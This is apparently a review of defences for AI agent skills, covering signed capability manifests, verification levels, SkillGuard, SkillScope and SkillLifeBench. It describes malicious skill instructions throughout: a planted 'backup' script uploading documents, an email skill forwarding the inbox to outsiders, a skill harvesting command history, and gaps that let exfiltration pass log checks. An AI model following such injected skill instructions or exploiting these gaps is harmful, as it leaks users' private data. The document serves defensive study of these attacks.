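Each skill has three parts, (M, content, σ), where M is a manifest, the content is SKILL.md and its scripts, and σ is a signature covering both. The manifest lists the signer, version number, security classification, verification level and capabilities. It is called a *capability manifest* because it declares, in machine-readable form, what the skill needs to read, write, run or contact. An entry can be specific, such as network access to one host or permission to delete files in one folder.

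The model separates reversible from irreversible actions. An action is reversible if the host can undo it without outside help, for example when it holds a file change in a buffer before committing it. Sending an email or making a payment is irreversible. Reversible actions never need approval, while irreversible ones may, depending on the verification level.

| Level | Evidence | Irreversible action in the manifest | Irreversible action not in the manifest |
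|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Ask | Ask |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its manifest | Allow and log | Ask |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with destructive agents | Allow and log, but stop if the log and the files disagree | Ask |
| Formal | There is also a machine-checkable proof | As for tested | Ask |

The operator decides who answers when the host asks. It can be a person, a fixed policy file or a remote service.

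The last column contradicts another part of the paper, where the host denies any action missing from the manifest. An implementer has to choose between denying these actions and asking the user about them. Denying them is safer, but a single forgotten entry can stop legitimate work. Asking avoids that problem but gives an attacker a chance to persuade the user.

The operator, or someone acting for the operator, sets the trust level before the host program starts, and neither the host nor the agent can raise it during a session. If the agent tries to edit a loaded skill, the host asks for approval and records the attempt. An edited skill has to be verified again before the next session. Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might raise such a score by arguing for it.

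### Approvals for one skill

Suppose a skill processes twelve letters every Friday. For each letter, the agent runs a redaction script, saves the result, emails it to a case worker and deletes the original. Saving is reversible because it goes through the buffer. The email and the deletion are irreversible. Metere doesn't classify starting a program, such as the redaction script, but it is safer to treat it as irreversible because the host can't undo whatever the program does. That makes three irreversible actions per letter, or 36 per run.

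| Week | What has happened | Level | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user has just installed the skill | Unverified | 36 |
| 2 | A reviewer has signed a manifest that covers the script, the case worker's address and the folder | Declared | 0 |
| 3 | One letter has to go to a different address | Declared | 1 |
| 4 | The skill has passed the test | Tested | 0 |
| 5 | The publisher has released a new version | Unverified | 36 |

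Verification would spare this user almost 1,900 prompts a year. The whole reduction comes from the reviewer's signature, because the tested level adds a safeguard but removes no further prompts. The scheme therefore depends heavily on how carefully the reviewer checks the skill.

The user wouldn't discover a secret upload in any of these weeks. In the first week she would see a request to run the redaction script, which she expects, and the upload would happen inside the script. The reference implementation's network guard could block the connection if it also covers programs the agent starts.

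### Matching the log to the files

The tested level uses a two-way criterion, which Metere calls *biconditional*. A run passes if the collection of changes it made to a chosen set of files or other objects equals the collection of irreversible actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed. To compare the two, the host reduces each entry to an operation and a target, such as "delete letter 3".

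If the log records twelve deletions but thirteen letters are gone, something bypassed the approval gate. If only eleven are gone, either the log is false or a deletion failed silently. The run also fails if the approval was to delete letter 3 but letter 4 is missing.

An honest run of the Friday job would fail the definition if it were taken literally. The saved copies change the files, but S omits them because the log lists them as reversible actions. The emails are in S but change none of the local files. To avoid this, an implementer would have to include saved reversible changes in S and add the mail account to the objects compared.

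Metere's main experiment avoided these problems because its simulated agents only read files and made irreversible changes. It covered 27,000 runs, some clean and some with a planted fault: a bypass, a false log entry, a silent failure or a wrong target. The criterion made no errors. That is good evidence that the program works as designed, but the equation rules out these four faults by definition, so the result provides little evidence about other attacks.

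Metere acknowledges the criterion's limits. It compares only operations and targets, so it can't detect harmful content written to an approved file. It also can't detect an agent that reads data and sends it out through a channel the log doesn't cover. A functional counterfeit that uploads each letter could therefore reach the tested level, unless another control blocked the upload. Needless calls also pass, because an extra read changes nothing and an extra approved deletion appears on both sides of the equation.

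### Permissions for each skill

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun et al., 2026) adapts Android's permission system to skills. Each entry in a skill's manifest allows an action, denies it or requires confirmation, and can restrict it to certain folders. When the host asks for confirmation, the user can allow the action once or for the session, or deny it.

Shell commands need special treatment because one command can do almost anything. After the host has allowed a command in principle, a small second agent reads it and any script it calls, and lists the permissions they need. In one test case, someone had added a "backup" script that would upload the user's document to a legitimate skill for editing Word files. SkillGuard blocked the script because the skill's manifest didn't include sending data to the web. An ordinary check of tool calls would have missed this altered path.

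The SkillGuard tests covered 50 cases with three agents. Each case had a clean skill and two malicious versions, one with a plausible added instruction and one with a blatant one.

| Measure | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, plausible instruction | 53 of 150 | 31 of 150 |
| Successful attacks, blatant instruction | 55 of 150 | 27 of 150 |
| Completed tasks | 108 of 124 | 100 of 124 |

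All eight lost tasks were on Codex CLI, where completion fell from 40 to 32 of 41 tasks. Token use rose by 24.7% on average. The sample is also less varied than it looks, since the manifests contained 171 entries with an average of 7.4 per skill, which suggests only about 23 distinct skills.

More importantly, the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean versions, so the attacker could not influence them. The test therefore resembles an attack in which someone tampers with a skill after review. An attacker who publishes a new skill can also write its manifest, and would declare the network permission there. A reviewer would then have to notice that a document editor doesn't need network access.

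Many of the remaining attacks used permissions the skill already had. One email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outsider, which needs the same permissions as sending ordinary email. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to particular domains, which would stop many uploads. An email skill would also need limits on recipients, because all its messages go through the same service.

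### Permissions for each task

A permission that suits one request can be excessive for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a real skill called deep-work that records focused work sessions and charts them. When a user asks for the chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect network settings and the user's command history for transmission.

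SkillScope judges each action a against the user's request p. The action is over-privileged if

type(a) ∈ T and (not Auth(a, p) or Unnec(a, p)).

T is a list of consequential action types, including access to sensitive data, transmission, running commands and making lasting changes. Auth means that the request authorizes the action, and Unnec means that the task still succeeds without it. Unnec makes SkillScope unusual among permission designs, because it covers some inflated paths as well as altered ones. The needless health checks would count because they run commands, but needless reads of harmless files would not, because that type of action isn't in T.

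The method works in four steps:

1. It draws a graph of the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts, and selects those that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. It generates user requests that should lead the agent to each suspicious action.
3. It runs each request twice, once normally and once with the action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still did the job.
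4. It rewrites the skill so that the agent takes the action only if the request calls for it.

SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills in a set of 200 that the researchers had labelled by hand, and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. The best of six existing scanners found 86 and wrongly flagged 12, but the comparison favours SkillScope because those scanners mainly look for malicious skills.

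SkillScope also flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces (9.6%). If the 6% false-alarm rate from the labelled set applied to these skills, roughly 3,900 of the flags would be false alarms. In a manual check of 300 flagged skills, however, about 94% of the flags appeared to be correct, so the benign skills in the labelled set were probably harder to judge than typical ones. Flagged skills aren't necessarily malicious, since a careless author can produce the same behaviour. Like other tests that remove a step, SkillScope would count a virus scan that found nothing as unnecessary.

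The rewriting reduced the over-privileged actions that agents carried out in the labelled set from 279 to 31 and preserved every legitimate task tested. However, the new conditions are instructions in SKILL.md, so they work only if the agent follows them. Wu and colleagues report that agents sometimes missed a condition surrounded by complicated text. A host that needs certainty would have to enforce the limits outside the model.

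### What a proof can cover

The formal level requires a proof that a skill uses only C, the set of capabilities declared in its manifest. In a second paper, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), Metere proposes three layers for producing this proof.

An analyser reads a script without running it and calculates a set of effects Ê that includes everything the script could do, and possibly more. If Ê ⊆ C, where C is the set of effects the manifest allows, the script can't exceed the manifest. For example, an analyser might prove that a redaction script reads files in one folder and never opens a connection. But if the script takes an address from a file, the analyser may have to assume that it could contact any host, and the script would then fail the check even if it only ever contacts permitted hosts.

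The same analysis doesn't work on instructions, because what a model does with them depends on its training, the rest of the prompt and chance. Metere therefore assumes that the model may request any tool call, and has the host reject those whose capability is not in C.

A solver searches every sequence of up to K calls for one that breaks the two-way criterion. With |C| capabilities and one label for everything else, there are (|C| + 1)^K sequences. With ten capabilities, eight calls give 11⁸ ≈ 214 million sequences, which a computer can search. Agents often make more than eight calls, and twenty calls give about 7 × 10²⁰ sequences, which is too many to check one by one.

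These layers can establish a boundary around the skill, but they can't prove that the agent behaves well inside it. If the manifest allows email, a proof about the skill's capabilities doesn't show that its instructions will lead the agent to send the right message, or to send only one.

The formal definition also requires more than the layers can guarantee. It counts every requested capability, even if the host refuses the request, so a model could violate it just by requesting an undeclared capability. The layers can at most guarantee that the host doesn't carry out such a request. The method is still a prototype, with 53 software tests and a demonstration on a sample skill.

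### When users approve everything

Metere's case for verification levels relies on the claim that people stop reading approval prompts when they get too many of them (approval fatigue). This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

The SkillGuard experiment gives an indirect estimate of how much protection an inattentive user would get, because the software automatically approved every request that the manifest covered. Attacks still fell by about half, so that part of the protection doesn't depend on the user's attention. An attentive user might have stopped more attacks, but might also have refused some legitimate actions.

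Session-wide approvals reduce the number of prompts without requiring a review. In the Friday job, a user who allowed each kind of action for the session would see about 3 prompts instead of 36, but each careless click would allow about 12 actions. SkillGuard keeps the original limits on folders and commands, so the approval doesn't extend to new ones.

Prompts are most useful when they show something the user can judge. In the example, the only prompt in the third week shows an unfamiliar address, and the user probably knows whether it is right. She is much less able to judge whether a script should run.

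### Skills that are harmful only together

Suppose one skill may read customer records but can't use the network, and another may send email but can't read files. Neither manifest is alarming on its own, but if an agent uses both skills in one session, the second can send out what the first has read. SkillGuard, as described, checks each action against a permission list for the whole session, so loading the email skill could also let the records skill send email. Tying permissions to the active skill would prevent this, but data could still pass between the skills through the agent's context. Preventing that requires tracking where the data came from.

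*SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 388 cases covering changes to skills, 65 of which involve effects that spread across several skill calls. It also tests 14 models on 60 tasks in which agents could inspect, choose and reconfigure skills. Under attack, the agents completed the user's task in 77.5% of the 840 runs. In 103 runs (12.3%), they completed both the user's task and the attacker's goal.

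Checking each action against what the user had authorized helped only partly. With two small Qwen models, the share of runs that completed the task without carrying out the attacker's goal rose from 31.5% to 46.7% in a group of cases that included combined skills, and from 67.4% to 72.5% on a separate set of 89 tasks. But across the models' runtime tasks, successful attacks went from 19 to 21. That increase could easily be chance, but the results suggest that the check mainly helped the agents finish their work and did little to stop attacks.

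Testing combinations of skills in advance is practical only for small collections. A registry with 98,380 skills has about 4.8 billion pairs. An organization that permits 50 skills has 1,225 pairs, which would take about 52 hours to test on one machine at SkillDetonate's 153 seconds per sandbox trial. Those 50 skills also form 19,600 groups of three. Comparing manifests is much faster. A program could list every pair in which one skill reads private data and the other can send data out, and a reviewer could decide which pairs an agent may load.
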